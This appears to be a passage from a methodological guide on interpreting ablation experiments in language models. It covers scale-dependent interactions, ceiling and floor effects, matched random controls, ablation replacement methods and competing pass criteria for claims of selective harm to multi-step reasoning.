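If an ablation lowers performance on every task by one logit, a coarse-ability task that starts at 98% accuracy falls to 94.7% (odds of 49 to 1 become 18 to 1), while a multi-step task that starts at 75% falls to 52.5% (3 to 1 becomes 1.1 to 1). The harms are 3.3 and 22.5 points, so S is 19.3 even though the damage is uniform. Multi-step tasks usually start lower, so the ceiling tends to favour a claim of selectivity. The bias reverses near the floor, where a free-answer task that starts at 5% loses only 3 points from the same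 fall, and real selective harm could go unnoticed.

The ceiling leaves some doubt about even the largest effect in Sheng and Fu's sparse model, on NESTED-OR proofs. Compounding can't explain it, but unequal margins might. If we treat the problems within a task as equally hard, the fall from 97.5% to 29.5% is about 4.5 logits. After the same fall, a model that had failed one single-rule problem in 20,000 would fail about one in 200. The model's perfect scores on 200 problems for each single rule would then be unsurprising. Accuracy can't rule this out, but the log odds of the correct answers could show whether the single-rule tasks had also lost 4.5 logits.

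### The verdict can depend on the scale

The one-step and five-step scores can support almost any conclusion, depending on how the researcher expresses the harm.

| Measure of harm | One-step (99.0% → 90.0%) | Five-step (95.1% → 59.0%) | Task harmed more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points lost | 9.0 | 36.0 | Five-step |
| Fall in log odds | 2.40 | 2.60 | Five-step, slightly |
| Growth in −ln(accuracy) | × 10.5 | × 10.5 | Neither |
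| Growth in error rate | × 10.0 | × 8.4 | One-step |

All of these measures are legitimate. If each error costs money, for example, the error rate might well matter most, and it grew more on the one-step task.

S and R are statistical interactions, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) explains why many interactions depend on the scale of measurement. It describes a hypothetical memory experiment in which people recall material after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and recall falls further under one of them. Forgetting is a loss of stored information, but the experiment measures only the probability of a correct response. That probability may rise with the quality of the information in a straight line or along a curve, so the larger drop in recall doesn't necessarily mean that people forget faster under that condition.

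Loftus drew four possible relationships, one straight and three that flatten towards the top, and used each to interpret the same data. Forgetting in the condition where recall fell further was faster than in the other condition under two of the relationships, equally fast under a third, and slower under the fourth. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) point out in *Buy three but get only two* that two effects may add up in the underlying quantity but look like an interaction because the measure is nonlinear. This happens in the compounding example, where task length and damage each contribute a fixed amount on the scale ln(−ln(accuracy)) and don't interact.

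If researchers know only that the measure rises whenever the underlying quantity does, they can trust only crossover interactions, in which one factor reverses the direction of the other's effect. Loftus showed that if the curve relating the measure to the quantity flattens towards the top, they can also trust interactions in which the scores spread apart at the high end, but not those in which the scores draw together there. Ablations tend to produce the untrustworthy pattern, because an intact model often does well on both tasks and the scores separate as the damage grows.

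Accuracy is a particularly awkward measure because each answer is either right or wrong and the average can't leave the range from 0 to 100%. Rohrer and Arslan's *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* lists both properties among the situations in which interactions can appear or disappear depending on the scale. Avoiding the ends of the range doesn't fully solve the problem. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) borrows an example from Loftus about a 100 km drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14. The same increase in speed saves different amounts of time, even though no ceiling or floor is involved.

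Psychologists had largely forgotten that a change of scale can remove some interactions by the time Wagenmakers and colleagues surveyed the field. Of 66 significant interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, only four clearly crossed over. When 100 students and academics saw a graph of such a removable interaction, four recognised the problem.

A control task that the ablation doesn't harm at all is much better evidence of selectivity than one that lost a few points, because no change of scale can turn zero harm into some harm. Wagenmakers and colleagues class such interactions as borderline because they depend on two scores being exactly equal. A statistically insignificant drop doesn't establish that the scores are equal, especially near chance or the ceiling, where tests have little power to detect a change.

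### The same problem in patients

Schizophrenia researchers faced this problem decades before anyone ablated a language model. Patients did worse than healthy people on almost every task, so researchers looked for tasks with an especially wide gap and took these as signs of specific deficits. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1984), a commentary on their 1973 book about disordered thought in schizophrenia, Loren and Jean Chapman recall coming to suspect that some of these findings, including their own, reflected patients' general deficit.

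Their explanation was that some tests separate able people from less able ones better than others do, whatever the tests measure. A test does this better when it is reliable and its scores are widely spread, and such tests tend to have items of middling difficulty. A person with a general deficit will fall furthest behind on these tests. The same reasoning applies to the logit example, because the points lost for a small fall in log odds are proportional to p(1 − p), which is also the variance of a single right-or-wrong item and is largest at 50%.

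*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily uneven damage can be read as selective. The researchers zeroed 1% of the parameters that mattered across several languages. In one seven-billion-parameter model, perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. They then trained classifiers on the models' activations to recover four properties of sentences, including length and grammatical structure. Performance fell on all four, and most on two structural ones. A figure caption states that the ablation "selectively disrupts" features tied to syntax and hierarchy, but elsewhere the paper describes the same ablation as a global disruption of language modelling, which is the safer description. After a collapse of that size, performance on the four tests would probably fall by different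 amounts even if the damage were general, because the tests have different baselines and reliabilities.

Chapman and Chapman recommended matching tasks on reliability and difficulty. In a *Psychological Bulletin* paper, they gave a longer list that included the shape of the score distribution and the mean, variance and shape of the distribution of item difficulty. They said that researchers should match the tasks on healthy people alone. The equivalent in an ablation study is to match them on unablated models.

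Some psychologists measure discriminating power directly. *The complex interaction between anxiety and cognition* compares a verbal and a spatial memory task by multiplying the variance of each task's baseline accuracy by its reliability. The verbal task scored 33.36 and the spatial task 49.25. The difference was not statistically significant (t = 1.92 with 23 degrees of freedom), and the paper concludes that the tasks were equally sensitive. The evidence for equality is weak because the spatial score is almost 50% higher and the test narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

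The variance in this calculation comes from differences between people, but a single language model is only one test-taker. Researchers could instead measure it across a family of related models, or across many copies of one model with different random damage.

Researchers who study brain lesions call the same problem a resource artefact. *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure* (Shallice, 1991) lists differences in the resources that tasks require as one possible artefact in inferences from patients. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) gives the example of a subsystem working at 50% of its capacity, which may be enough for one task but too little for another that depends on the same subsystem. Similarly, many people who can walk normally can hardly run, although both use the same legs. Neuropsychologists responded by looking for double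 dissociations, in which a different injury produces the opposite pattern.

In a progressive disease, general damage can look selective at first because harder abilities fail before easier ones. According to *Item response theory analysis of cognitive tests in people with dementia*, a systematic review, patients lose the ability to give the date or recall a list of words early in the disease, and the ability to name a pencil late. A clinician who tested a patient only once, early on, might see a selective loss of memory and orientation. Later tests would show the easier abilities failing as well. A multi-step task may likewise be the first to fail under an ablation only because it needs more of the model's capacity.

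### Matching the baselines

Mechanistic Validity recommends giving both tasks a similar baseline, which largely removes the advantage that a ceiling gives the easier task. The best baseline is in the middle of the scale. If both tasks start at 75% and have the same chance score, a uniform fall of one logit lowers both scores by 22.5 points.

Matching tasks on their starting scores doesn't stop errors from compounding across steps. Suppose a one-step task and a five-step task both start at 80%, and an ablation makes one step in twenty fail at random. The one-step score falls to 76% and the five-step score to 62%, so S is 14 even though the starting scores were equal.

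Matching baseline scores can also change what the tasks measure. To lower a recall score to 80%, a researcher might have to ask about obscure facts, which the model may store less securely than the facts in the multi-step questions. Raising the multi-step score might mean choosing famous examples that the model can answer from memory. Keeping only the questions that the model answers correctly does not help either, because both baselines are then 100% but the model may have answered one set easily and the other only narrowly.

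### Using a graded measure

A graded measure can detect damage that doesn't change the model's answer. Huang measured the log-probability that GPT-2 assigned to the correct answer. On a task of copying a word from earlier in the prompt, the model was right 99.5% of the time, but its average log-probability was −0.83, equivalent to a probability of about 0.44. Zeroing one of five important attention heads reduced the log-probability by an average of 0.41, which multiplies the probability by about two-thirds. Accuracy might not change after such a loss, because the correct word only has to remain more probable than every alternative.

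Log-probability brings back some of the earlier problems. The log-probability of an answer is the sum over its tokens, so damage that lowers it by 0.1 per token lowers it by 0.5 on a five-token answer. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens corrects this. A probability can't exceed 1, so log-probability also has a ceiling of 0, and the same damage lowers it less when the starting probability is high. A fall of one logit lowers it by 0.034 from a starting probability of 0.98 and by 0.357 from 0.75. Log odds avoid this tenfold difference because they fall by one logit in both cases.

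Log odds are also a choice of scale, so Loftus's argument applies to them too. The choice is reasonable if general damage lowers the log odds of both tasks equally. Researchers can check this by damaging the model at random and comparing how much the log odds of each task fall.

### Sweeping the strength and the number of steps

An ablation at a single strength shows the effect of only one level of damage, just as one early test of a dementia patient shows only one stage of decline. Researchers can remove a growing fraction of a direction, or a growing number of heads, and plot the multi-step and coarse-ability scores at each strength. If the damage is general and the multi-step task just fails first, the coarse-ability score should also fall as the ablation gets stronger. In the compounding example, S rises to 53.5 and then declines as the drop in the one-step score catches up with the drop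 in the multi-step score. If the ablation is selective, the coarse-ability score should stay level even after the multi-step score reaches its floor.

A large enough intervention will break any model, so a collapse in the coarse-ability score after the researcher has removed half the network doesn't refute a claim about a few heads. The informative part of a sweep of intervention strengths is the range where the multi-step score is falling, and the tested strengths have to be close enough together to show the decline.

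Researchers can also test a model at a range of task difficulties. Vision scientists do something similar with psychometric functions, which relate performance to a property of the stimulus. *Windows to the soul*, a paper on schizophrenia, recommends these functions for avoiding the problem of the generalised deficit, partly because a shallow curve can reveal that a patient is responding inconsistently.

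For an ablated model, the natural variable is the number of steps. Under compounding, log accuracy is k ln q, so a plot of log accuracy against k is a straight line through zero, and general damage makes it steeper. Damage to the joining of steps gives a different line. Let each of the k − 1 joins succeed with probability c:

ln(accuracy) = k ln q + (k − 1) ln c

If q stays at 0.99 and c falls from 1 to 0.88, accuracy on five-step problems drops to 57%, close to the 59% that general damage produced. But the one-step score stays the same, and extending the line back to k = 0 gives −ln c, or 0.13, instead of zero. Scores on tasks with two, three and four steps show whether the points lie on such a line.

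With at least three strengths and three task lengths, a test called double cancellation becomes available. Loftus illustrates it with invented scores that have no particular subject. Here they appear as accuracies at three strengths of ablation:

| | Three steps | Two steps | One step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Mild ablation | 45 | 50 | 65 |
| Strong ablation | 10 | 35 | 55 |

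Suppose damage and task length have additive effects on some underlying quantity, and accuracy rises with that quantity. The unablated model does better on two steps (70) than the mildly ablated model does on one (65), and the mildly ablated model does better on three steps (45) than the strongly ablated model does on two (35). Adding these two inequalities cancels the effects of the mild ablation and the two-step task, so the unablated model should do better on three steps than the strongly ablated model does on one. It does worse (50 versus 55), so no change of scale can remove the interaction. If the strongly ablated model had scored 40 on one step, the prediction would hold, and a change of scale could remove the interaction.

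### State-trace plots

Loftus's argument applies a single scale to all the scores. But accuracy may depend on ability differently in different tasks, so a researcher can't assume that 10 points represent the same difference in ability on both. State-trace analysis, another method from psychology, avoids this comparison. The researcher plots the multi-step score against the coarse-ability score, with one point for each intervention at each strength. If both scores rise with a single underlying variable, such as the model's general health, all the points must lie on one rising curve. The tasks can respond differently to that variable, but this changes only the shape of the curve.

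Two points rule out a rising curve if the one with the higher coarse-ability score has the lower multi-step score. In the invented example, the targeted ablation left scores of 84% on the coarse-ability task and 35% on the multi-step task, while the control intervention left 83% and 68%. The amount of general damage can't explain both results on its own, assuming that 84 is really higher than 83. In the variant where the multi-step task was fragile, the control intervention left 86% and 42%. Both scores then rise together, from (84, 35) for the targeted ablation to (86, 42) for the control and (90, 80) for the unablated model, so general damage would be enough to explain the results.

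Real scores contain noise, and the first of these conclusions depends on a difference of one point. If the control intervention had left coarse-ability accuracy at 85%, a single curve could pass through all three points, because the analysis allows any rising curve, even an implausibly steep one. That curve would have to climb 33 points in multi-step accuracy within one point of coarse-ability accuracy. *The monotonic linear model* (2024), published in *Psychological Methods*, gives a statistical treatment of interactions that a change of scale can remove, but ablation studies will also need large test sets and several strengths of each intervention.

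The two interventions must do comparable amounts of damage. Sheng and Fu's control ablation on the AND-OR-AND task reduced every score to zero, and a point at zero on both axes fits any rising curve. Ceilings are also a problem. If several interventions leave the coarse-ability score at 100%, their points form a vertical row, which a single variable could still explain if the control task is too easy to reveal the damage.

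Hong and colleagues' sweep gives a clearer pattern. Scores on word problems and recall questions moved in opposite directions, so the points can't all lie on a single rising curve. A single variable could still explain this if it helps with word problems and hinders recall, but a state-trace plot can't identify that variable.

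## Comparing the ablation with other interventions of equal size

Even an untargeted ablation can harm one task more than another. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, searched for small sets of attention heads that a model needs for one capability, such as mathematics or writing code. Zeroing five selected heads lowered scores on the matching benchmarks by up to 60% and largely spared unrelated tasks. To interpret such a result, readers need to know how zeroing five random heads would affect the same tasks.

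Ablating random heads might well harm mathematics more than other tasks, because mathematics seems to use more of the model. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) gave every attention head in four Llama models a gate that could pass anywhere from none to all of the head's output. They trained the gates to improve the model's predictions on a task, while a small penalty pushed them to close. If a gate stayed open, its head was probably helping. By this measure, 52.6% of heads helped with mathematics, 25.6% with syntax and 27.4% with common-sense questions. Five random heads would include, on average, 2.6 that help with mathematics but only 1.3 that help with syntax. These shares are rough, because a head's role often changed from one training run to the next, but mathematics also had many more heads that helped in every run.

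R corrects for such a difference between tasks only if the targeted and control interventions are of equal size, and "equal size" can mean several things.

| What the control matches | Alternative explanation it removes | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heads, neurons or directions | Losing that many parts harms the model, whichever parts they are | Where the parts are and how much they do |
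| Layers | Losing parts of those layers harms the model, whichever parts they are | How much each part does |
| Norm (length) of an added vector | A push of that strength harms the model in any direction | How sensitive later layers are to the direction |
| Amount of activation removed | Losing that much signal harms the model, whatever it encodes | How much later layers depend on the signal |
| Loss of language-modelling quality | The model has become worse at language in general | Which general abilities it has lost |

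### The same number of parts

Amnesic probing was an early use of a control matched by the number of directions removed. Elazar and colleagues would conclude that BERT used a grammatical property only if erasing it harmed the model's predictions more than removing the same number of random directions. By this rule, they found no evidence that BERT's final layer used phrase boundaries to predict words. Erasing information about where phrases start meant removing 36 directions, which raised accuracy from 94.00% to 94.21%, while removing 36 random directions lowered it to 93.75%.

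The random control stops working when the ablation removes many directions. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and erasing dependency labels took 738 directions. Any two 738-dimensional subspaces of that space share at least 708 dimensions (738 + 738 − 768), so the random control removed almost the same subspace as the targeted ablation. In a second experiment, Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict. The count of removed directions reached 820, more than the 768 dimensions available, and accuracy was the same 4.67% after both interventions.

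A more precise removal method helps with this comparison. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares mean projection and LEACE with the original removal procedure. With the original procedure, random removal harmed the main task more than targeted removal in two of three cases. This never happened with mean projection or LEACE, probably because they change the activation much less, so the random removal of equal size is also smaller.

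Ablations that remove the same number of components can also do very different amounts of damage. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) describes an experiment on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model built from two kinds of layer. Removing 18 layers of one kind raised perplexity to 268,337, while removing 18 random layers raised it to 1,748,920 on average, 6.5 times as high. Results from controls that removed six random layers varied widely, because some happened to remove critical early layers.

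### The same layers

If the selected heads are mostly in critical layers, ablating random heads from the whole model is too mild a control. Researchers can avoid this by drawing the control heads from the same layers. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) does this for four tasks in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which each have about a billion active parameters. The tasks included indirect-object identification, greater-than and successor sequences, in which the model must continue a series such as days of the week or consecutive numbers.

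For each task, Xu selected heads by where they attend. On successor sequences, for example, Xu chose the five heads that attended most strongly to the latest item. Xu then mean-ablated them together and compared the harm with that from ablating five other heads in the same layers. The first comparison used one random set of control heads, and a later one used ten.

| Task and model | Harm from selected heads | Harm from one random set | Harm from ten random sets (mean ± standard deviation) |
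|---|---|---|---|
| Successor, OLMo | 80.5 | 40.7 | 57.5 ± 18.1 |
| Successor, Pythia | 38.1 | 3.4 | 21.0 ± 29.5 |
| Successor, OLMoE | 1.7 | 43 | 21.3 ± 31.7 |
| Greater-than, Pythia | 68.6 | under 1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Indirect object, OLMoE | 18 | 0.6 | 0.5 ± 5.1 |

Removing the five selected heads from OLMo lowered its accuracy by 80.5 points, but removing random heads also lowered it by 40.7. The selected heads were all in layer 0, the first layer, which does much of the initial processing of the input. Xu concludes that removing any five heads from that layer is destructive. In a comparison with ten random sets, removing the selected heads lowered accuracy only 1.4 times as much as removing a random set did on average. This ratio may be too low, because removing the selected heads took OLMo's accuracy from 80.5% to zero, and it could not fall any further.

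The Pythia result changed more. Ablating the selected heads appeared to do 11 times as much harm as ablating the first random set, but only 1.8 times as much as the average of ten random sets. Results for individual random sets ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 73 points, so ablating at least one of them did almost twice as much harm as ablating the selected heads.

Layer 0 can't explain this, because Pythia's selected heads were in layers 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8. More likely, some random sets included heads that attend to the previous token. Xu found a group of these heads in Pythia, and ablating it reduced performance on successor sequences by 28.0 points. If so, those random sets were not neutral controls, because they contained heads that the task depends on.

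The results for greater-than in Pythia are much clearer. Ablating the selected heads lowered performance by 68.6 points, while ablating any of the ten random sets had no noticeable effect. For indirect objects in OLMoE, Xu reports a ratio of 34, but the exact figure means little because the average control harm was only half a point. The gap of 17.5 points is easier to interpret, and it is more than three times the standard deviation of the controls.

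Xu compared interventions on one task at a time, so the results cover only the multi-step side of the two-by-two table. Even a large gap between interventions doesn't show that the model can still do other tasks. For example, an OLMo model without its five selected heads might be unable to continue a sequence because it can no longer read the sequence.

### How many random sets to draw

An earlier paper by Xu, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), recommends using a single random set when the control effect is small and always in the same direction. It reran its controls with eight more random sets per model, on a task that involves repeating an earlier pattern. In OLMo, the results had a standard deviation of only 0.40 points, and the original set was at the median. In Pythia, the results depended heavily on which set was used.

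The Pythia result on successor sequences shows why this advice is risky. One random set can't show how much the harm varies between sets, yet a researcher following the advice could have stopped after one because a control harm of 3.4 points looks small. If a quarter of all random sets are destructive, the chance of drawing no destructive set is 75% with one draw and about 6% with ten.

The number of random sets also limits how small the p-value can be. Huang calculates it as (k + 1) / (B + 1), where B is the number of random sets and k is the number that do at least as much harm as the selected heads. With ten sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09. Reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 requires at least 19 sets.

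Huang used 1,000 sets of five heads in GPT-2 small. This took little compute because Huang had already ablated each of the model's 144 heads separately and only had to average five of those effects for each set. But if two heads do the same job, so that the model can manage without either one but not without both, averaging their separate effects shows almost no harm. Removing heads together, as Xu did, would reveal the harm.

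### The same strength

The number of directions removed is a poor measure of an ablation's size, since researchers often remove only one. When researchers add a vector to the residual stream, as Hong and colleagues did, they can compare it with a random vector of the same norm. When they project out a direction ŵ, matching norms doesn't help, because ŵ always has length one, while the amount removed from the activation h, |h · ŵ|, varies.

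Ablating a random direction usually removes very little of an activation. In a space with d dimensions, the component along a random direction has on average 1/d of the activation's squared length. With 4,096 dimensions, the removed component is typically about 1/64, or 1.6%, of the activation's length. The component along a direction that researchers have fitted to a concept may be far larger. Random directions, which also serve as controls for the J-space ablation, can look harmless because they remove so little.

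*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) includes a partial comparison of this kind. The experiment projected a random direction out at all 80 layers of a model and counted how often a particular behaviour appeared in 50 answers. In two runs it appeared 19 and 23 times, compared with 21 and 23 times without the ablation. The wording changed in 42 and 44 of the answers, so the intervention had some effect, but not necessarily one as strong as the targeted ablation's. A slight disturbance can change one word, and every later word may then differ.

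A stricter approach is to match the amount of activation removed. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) does this for features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate components. The control starts with no features and adds untargeted ones in random order until their combined contribution to the residual stream is about as long as that of the targeted features:

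| ‖v_control‖ − ‖v_target‖ | ≤ τ ‖v_target‖

Here v is the vector that each ablation removes and τ is the permitted error. For example, τ = 0.05 allows a difference of 5%. The two sets may contain different numbers of features, because a few strong features can contribute as much as many weak ones.

Whether an ablation appears selective can depend on which measure of size the researcher matches. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), ablating one attention head in Gemma 4 31B did 2.8 times as much harm as ablating heads with a similar activation norm, but only 1.2 times as much as ablating heads whose output weights had a similar norm. A head's contribution to the residual stream is its activation multiplied by its output weights, so it would be better to match the norm of that product than either norm alone.

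Two heads of equal strength may still differ greatly in importance. *Borrowed Geometry* also used four properties, including both norms, to predict the harm from ablating each of the 32 heads in that layer. Together, the properties explained only 15% of the variation in harm. Matching on strength rules out one explanation for the harm, but it doesn't ensure that the control would be equally harmful if the claim were false.

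### What replaces the removed part

Ablating the same head can cause different amounts of harm depending on which values replace its output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways the replacement can cause harm: deletion, where the model loses information about the prompt, and spoofing, where the replacement gives later layers false or contradictory information.

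Suppose a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and one head passes on the word "spider". Resample ablation might replace that head's output with its output from a prompt about bees. This removes "spider" but also adds "bee", so the model may answer 6. Zero ablation avoids this mistake but may put the later layers in a state that never occurred in training. Mean ablation uses a more typical value, although an average over many animals may not resemble the output for any of them.

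Li and Janson's solution is to use the constant that does the least harm. If M(X) is the model's normal prediction for a prompt X, and M(X, a) is its prediction when the constant a replaces the part's output, the optimal constant is

a* = argmin_a E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

L measures how far the two predictions differ, and E averages over prompts from the task. A constant contains no information about the prompt, so using any constant deletes everything that the part would have contributed. Zero and mean ablation also use constants, so neither can do less harm than a*. Resample ablation uses a randomly chosen value that is independent of the prompt, so its expected harm is an average over constants, which can't be lower than the minimum. Any harm beyond that of a* must therefore come from spoofing.

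Li and Janson tested attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on indirect-object identification. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much harm as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Almost nine-tenths of the harm from zeroing a typical component thus came from using zero as the replacement value. Even the best replacement value may mislead the model a little, so the harm from optimal ablation is an upper limit on the effect of deleting the component.

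The choice of method also changed which components seemed important. Li and Janson compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a nearly identical prompt with different names, so that it stays consistent with most of the model's input. Optimal ablation ranked the components in much the same order as counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

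Using the same method for the targeted and control ablations doesn't guarantee equal spoofing. Suppose one head's output averages 10 and varies by about 1 between prompts, while another's averages 0 and also varies by about 1. They may carry the same amount of information, but zeroing shifts the first by about 10 and the second by about 1. If the first head is the target and the second is the control, the target will probably look more important. Mean ablation avoids this mismatch because it shifts both by about 1.

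Optimal ablation complicates the measurement of selectivity because its replacement constant depends on the task. Fitting the constant separately to the multi-step and coarse-ability tasks produces two different interventions, but S is supposed to compare both tasks under the same intervention. A researcher could instead fit a single constant to a mixture of both tasks. The researcher would also need to fit the control heads' constants in this way, to avoid comparing a carefully chosen replacement in the targeted heads with a crude one in the control heads.

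### Two ways to zero the same head

All these comparisons assume that the code ablates the part named in the claim. Huang found an existing program that didn't. In GPT-2 small, each layer has 12 attention heads, and their outputs z_1 to z_12 contain 64 numbers each. The layer combines them into a vector o of 768 numbers:

o = W_1 z_1 + W_2 z_2 + … + W_12 z_12

W_i contains the weights that write head i's output into the residual stream. To ablate head 3, the program should have set z_3 to zero, which would have removed W_3 z_3 and left the other terms unchanged. Instead, it zeroed the third block of 64 numbers in o, after the layer had already mixed the heads together. This removed a slice of every head's contribution and left most of head 3's in place.

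Huang ran both versions on a task of copying a word from earlier in the prompt. The harm measured for each head in one version was almost uncorrelated with the harm measured in the other (r = 0.057), and the two versions shared none of their five most important heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001, and the top five heads again did not overlap.

A matched control would not have revealed this mistake. Random heads ablated by the same faulty program would match the selected ones in number and layer, and ablating the selected ones might still do more harm, because some slices of o matter more than others. Huang's remedy is to test the code directly, checking that the ablation changes only the chosen head's part of the input to W and that switching it off restores the original output exactly.

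With the correct version, Huang used half of the copying examples to select five heads and the other half to measure their effect. This split matters because the five heads whose ablation does the most harm in one sample may rank highest partly by luck, an advantage that random heads don't have. On the second half, ablating a selected head lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads in the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets from the whole model had as large an effect as the selected heads, so the selected heads clearly matter for copying.

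It is less clear that the selected heads matter specifically for copying. Ablating them did 0.139 less harm on arithmetic, the control task, than on copying (S = 0.139). This implies that the ablation also lowered the log-probability of correct sums by about 0.273, two-thirds of its effect on copying. For random sets, S averaged 0.011, so R was 0.128. But about 8% of the random sets had an S at least as large as the selected set's (p = 0.078). Huang then ran a larger test with 500 examples per task, having committed in advance to report the result. S fell to 0.056 and p rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2, by contrast, S was 0.492 and p was 0.001.

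Arithmetic was a poor control task because both models scored 0% on it even when intact. Log-probability could still fall, but the models had no arithmetic ability to lose, so the drop may only mean that they had become worse at predicting numbers. A task that GPT-2 can do would make a better comparison.

### When the targeted ablation wrecks the model

The multilingual lesion study by Cui and colleagues shows the limits of matching interventions by number of weights. It tested the damaged models' linguistic knowledge and how well their activations predicted brain activity in scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. After the researchers zeroed 1% of the weights that mattered across all three languages, the correlation between predicted and recorded activity fell by an average of 60.32%.

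Cui and colleagues also zeroed random weights to check whether losing any 1% of the weights would have had the same effect. However, the targeted lesion raised one model's perplexity from under 7 to nearly 4 million, and a model that damaged would probably predict brain activity badly whatever it had lost. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the random control doesn't fully settle the matter.

Prediction of brain activity suffered most in regions that specialise in language. This pattern has been used to argue that general damage is less plausible, but it doesn't help much to separate the explanations. The intact models predicted activity best in those regions, so general damage would also be expected to lower the scores most there.

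Their other lesions offer a better comparison. They zeroed 1% of the weights that mattered especially for English, and did the same for Chinese and French. In one of the Mistral models, each lesion reduced the prediction of brain activity most in native speakers of the matching language. Each lesion can serve as a control for the others because the researchers chose all three by the same method and made them the same size. A general loss of quality can't easily explain why the most affected group changes with the lesion. The effects did overlap, with the English and French lesions both affecting English and French speakers more than Chinese speakers.

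For the lesion that affected all languages, Cui and colleagues recommend varying the number of zeroed weights and comparing lesions that cause the same loss of language-modelling quality. Enlarging the random lesion until the model's perplexity also reached 4 million would only produce two models that can barely predict text. It would be more useful to shrink the targeted lesion until it raises perplexity only from 7 to, say, 10, and then zero random weights until perplexity reaches the same value. If the targeted lesion still reduces brain prediction more, a general loss of language ability cannot fully explain the difference.

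The same approach works for a multi-step task. Researchers can match the interventions on harm to the coarse-ability task instead of perplexity. If both interventions cost that task the same number of points, the two coarse-ability harms cancel in R:

R = multi-step harm (targeted) − multi-step harm (control)

This version of R compares scores on a single task, so it doesn't need to assume that a point on one task is equivalent to a point on another. In the invented example, the targeted ablation lowered the coarse-ability score by 6 points and the control lowered it by 7, so the two were already closely matched on that task. R was 34, and the difference in harm to the multi-step task was 33.

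Matching on perplexity requires choosing the text carefully. If many passages in the text require multi-step reasoning, even a perfectly selective ablation will raise perplexity. The control then has to do extra general damage to reach the same level, which will usually harm the multi-step task as well and make R too small.

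## Turning the comparison into a pass criterion

To decide whether an ablation passes, the researcher needs a rule for which combinations of the four harms count as selective. Several rules are available, and the same ablation can pass one and fail another.

### Five rules on one table

The invented model scores 80% on the multi-step task and 90% on the coarse-ability task. Suppose the researcher uses 20 random sets of heads as controls. On average, ablating a random set lowers the multi-step score by 12 points and the coarse-ability score by 7, so the control S is 5. The most destructive set lowers the multi-step score by 28 points.

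The table applies five rules to five targeted ablations. The rules require a positive S, a selectivity ratio of at least 2, a positive R, a coarse-ability harm of at most 5 points, and more multi-step harm than any random set causes.

| Ablation | Multi-step harm | Coarse-ability harm | S > 0 | Ratio ≥ 2 | R > 0 | Coarse-ability harm ≤ 5 | Multi-step harm > 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 6 | pass (39) | pass (7.5) | pass (34) | fail | pass |
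| B | 8 | 1 | pass (7) | pass (8) | pass (2) | pass | fail |
| C | 50 | 30 | pass (20) | fail (1.7) | pass (15) | fail | pass |
| D | 6 | 2 | pass (4) | pass (3) | fail (−1) | pass | fail |
| E | 40 | −1 | pass (41) | fail (−40) | pass (36) | pass | pass |

All five ablations have a positive S, but so do many ablations that cause general damage. Ablation C has a positive R even though it cut the model's coarse-ability score by a third. Ablation B also has a positive R, even though it harmed the multi-step task less than an average random set did, because the random sets harmed the coarse-ability task more than B did. Ablation E is probably the best evidence of selectivity in the table. It fails the ratio rule only because the coarse-ability score rose by a point, which makes the ratio negative.

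A cap on harm to coarse abilities is useless by itself, since an ablation that does nothing will pass. It is also not enough to require only that an ablation harm multi-step ability more than any control does, because an ablation that destroys the model will pass.

Under a better rule, a targeted ablation passes if it harms the multi-step task more than the control intervention does and harms the coarse-ability task no more than the control does. With the average random set as the control, A and E pass, and B, C and D fail. Any ablation that passes also has a positive R, but B and C fail despite having a positive R. Each comparison involves only one task, so changing a task's scale can't reverse it. If the control reduces every score to zero, no ablation can pass, whereas Sheng and Fu's R reached 70 points in that situation for an ablation that did nothing. An absolute cap on harm to the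 coarse-ability task is still worth adding, in case the control itself harms that task a lot.

The rules also disagree about real results. The heads Huang selected in GPT-2 had positive S and R, and ablating them harmed copying more than ablating any random set did. But the harm to copying was only about 1.5 times the harm to arithmetic. The result fails the combined rule too, because ablating random sets did far less harm to arithmetic on average (roughly 0.018, compared with 0.273).

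### The threshold of 2.0

*Criterion E3 — Selectivity* calls a selectivity ratio of 2.0 or more a reasonable threshold for passing, but gives no derivation and cites no data. Other pages of the same framework use different numbers. Mechanistic Validity's *External Validity* requires a ratio above 3.0 and classes anything between 1.5 and 3.0 as low selectivity, so an ablation with a ratio of 2.5 would pass on one page and fail on the other. The framework's specificity ratio, which divides one proportional fall by another, needs only to exceed 1.0. *Criterion C3 — Task Specificity* also uses a two-to-one ratio, but it divides a circuit's scores on two tasks instead of the harms from ablating it.

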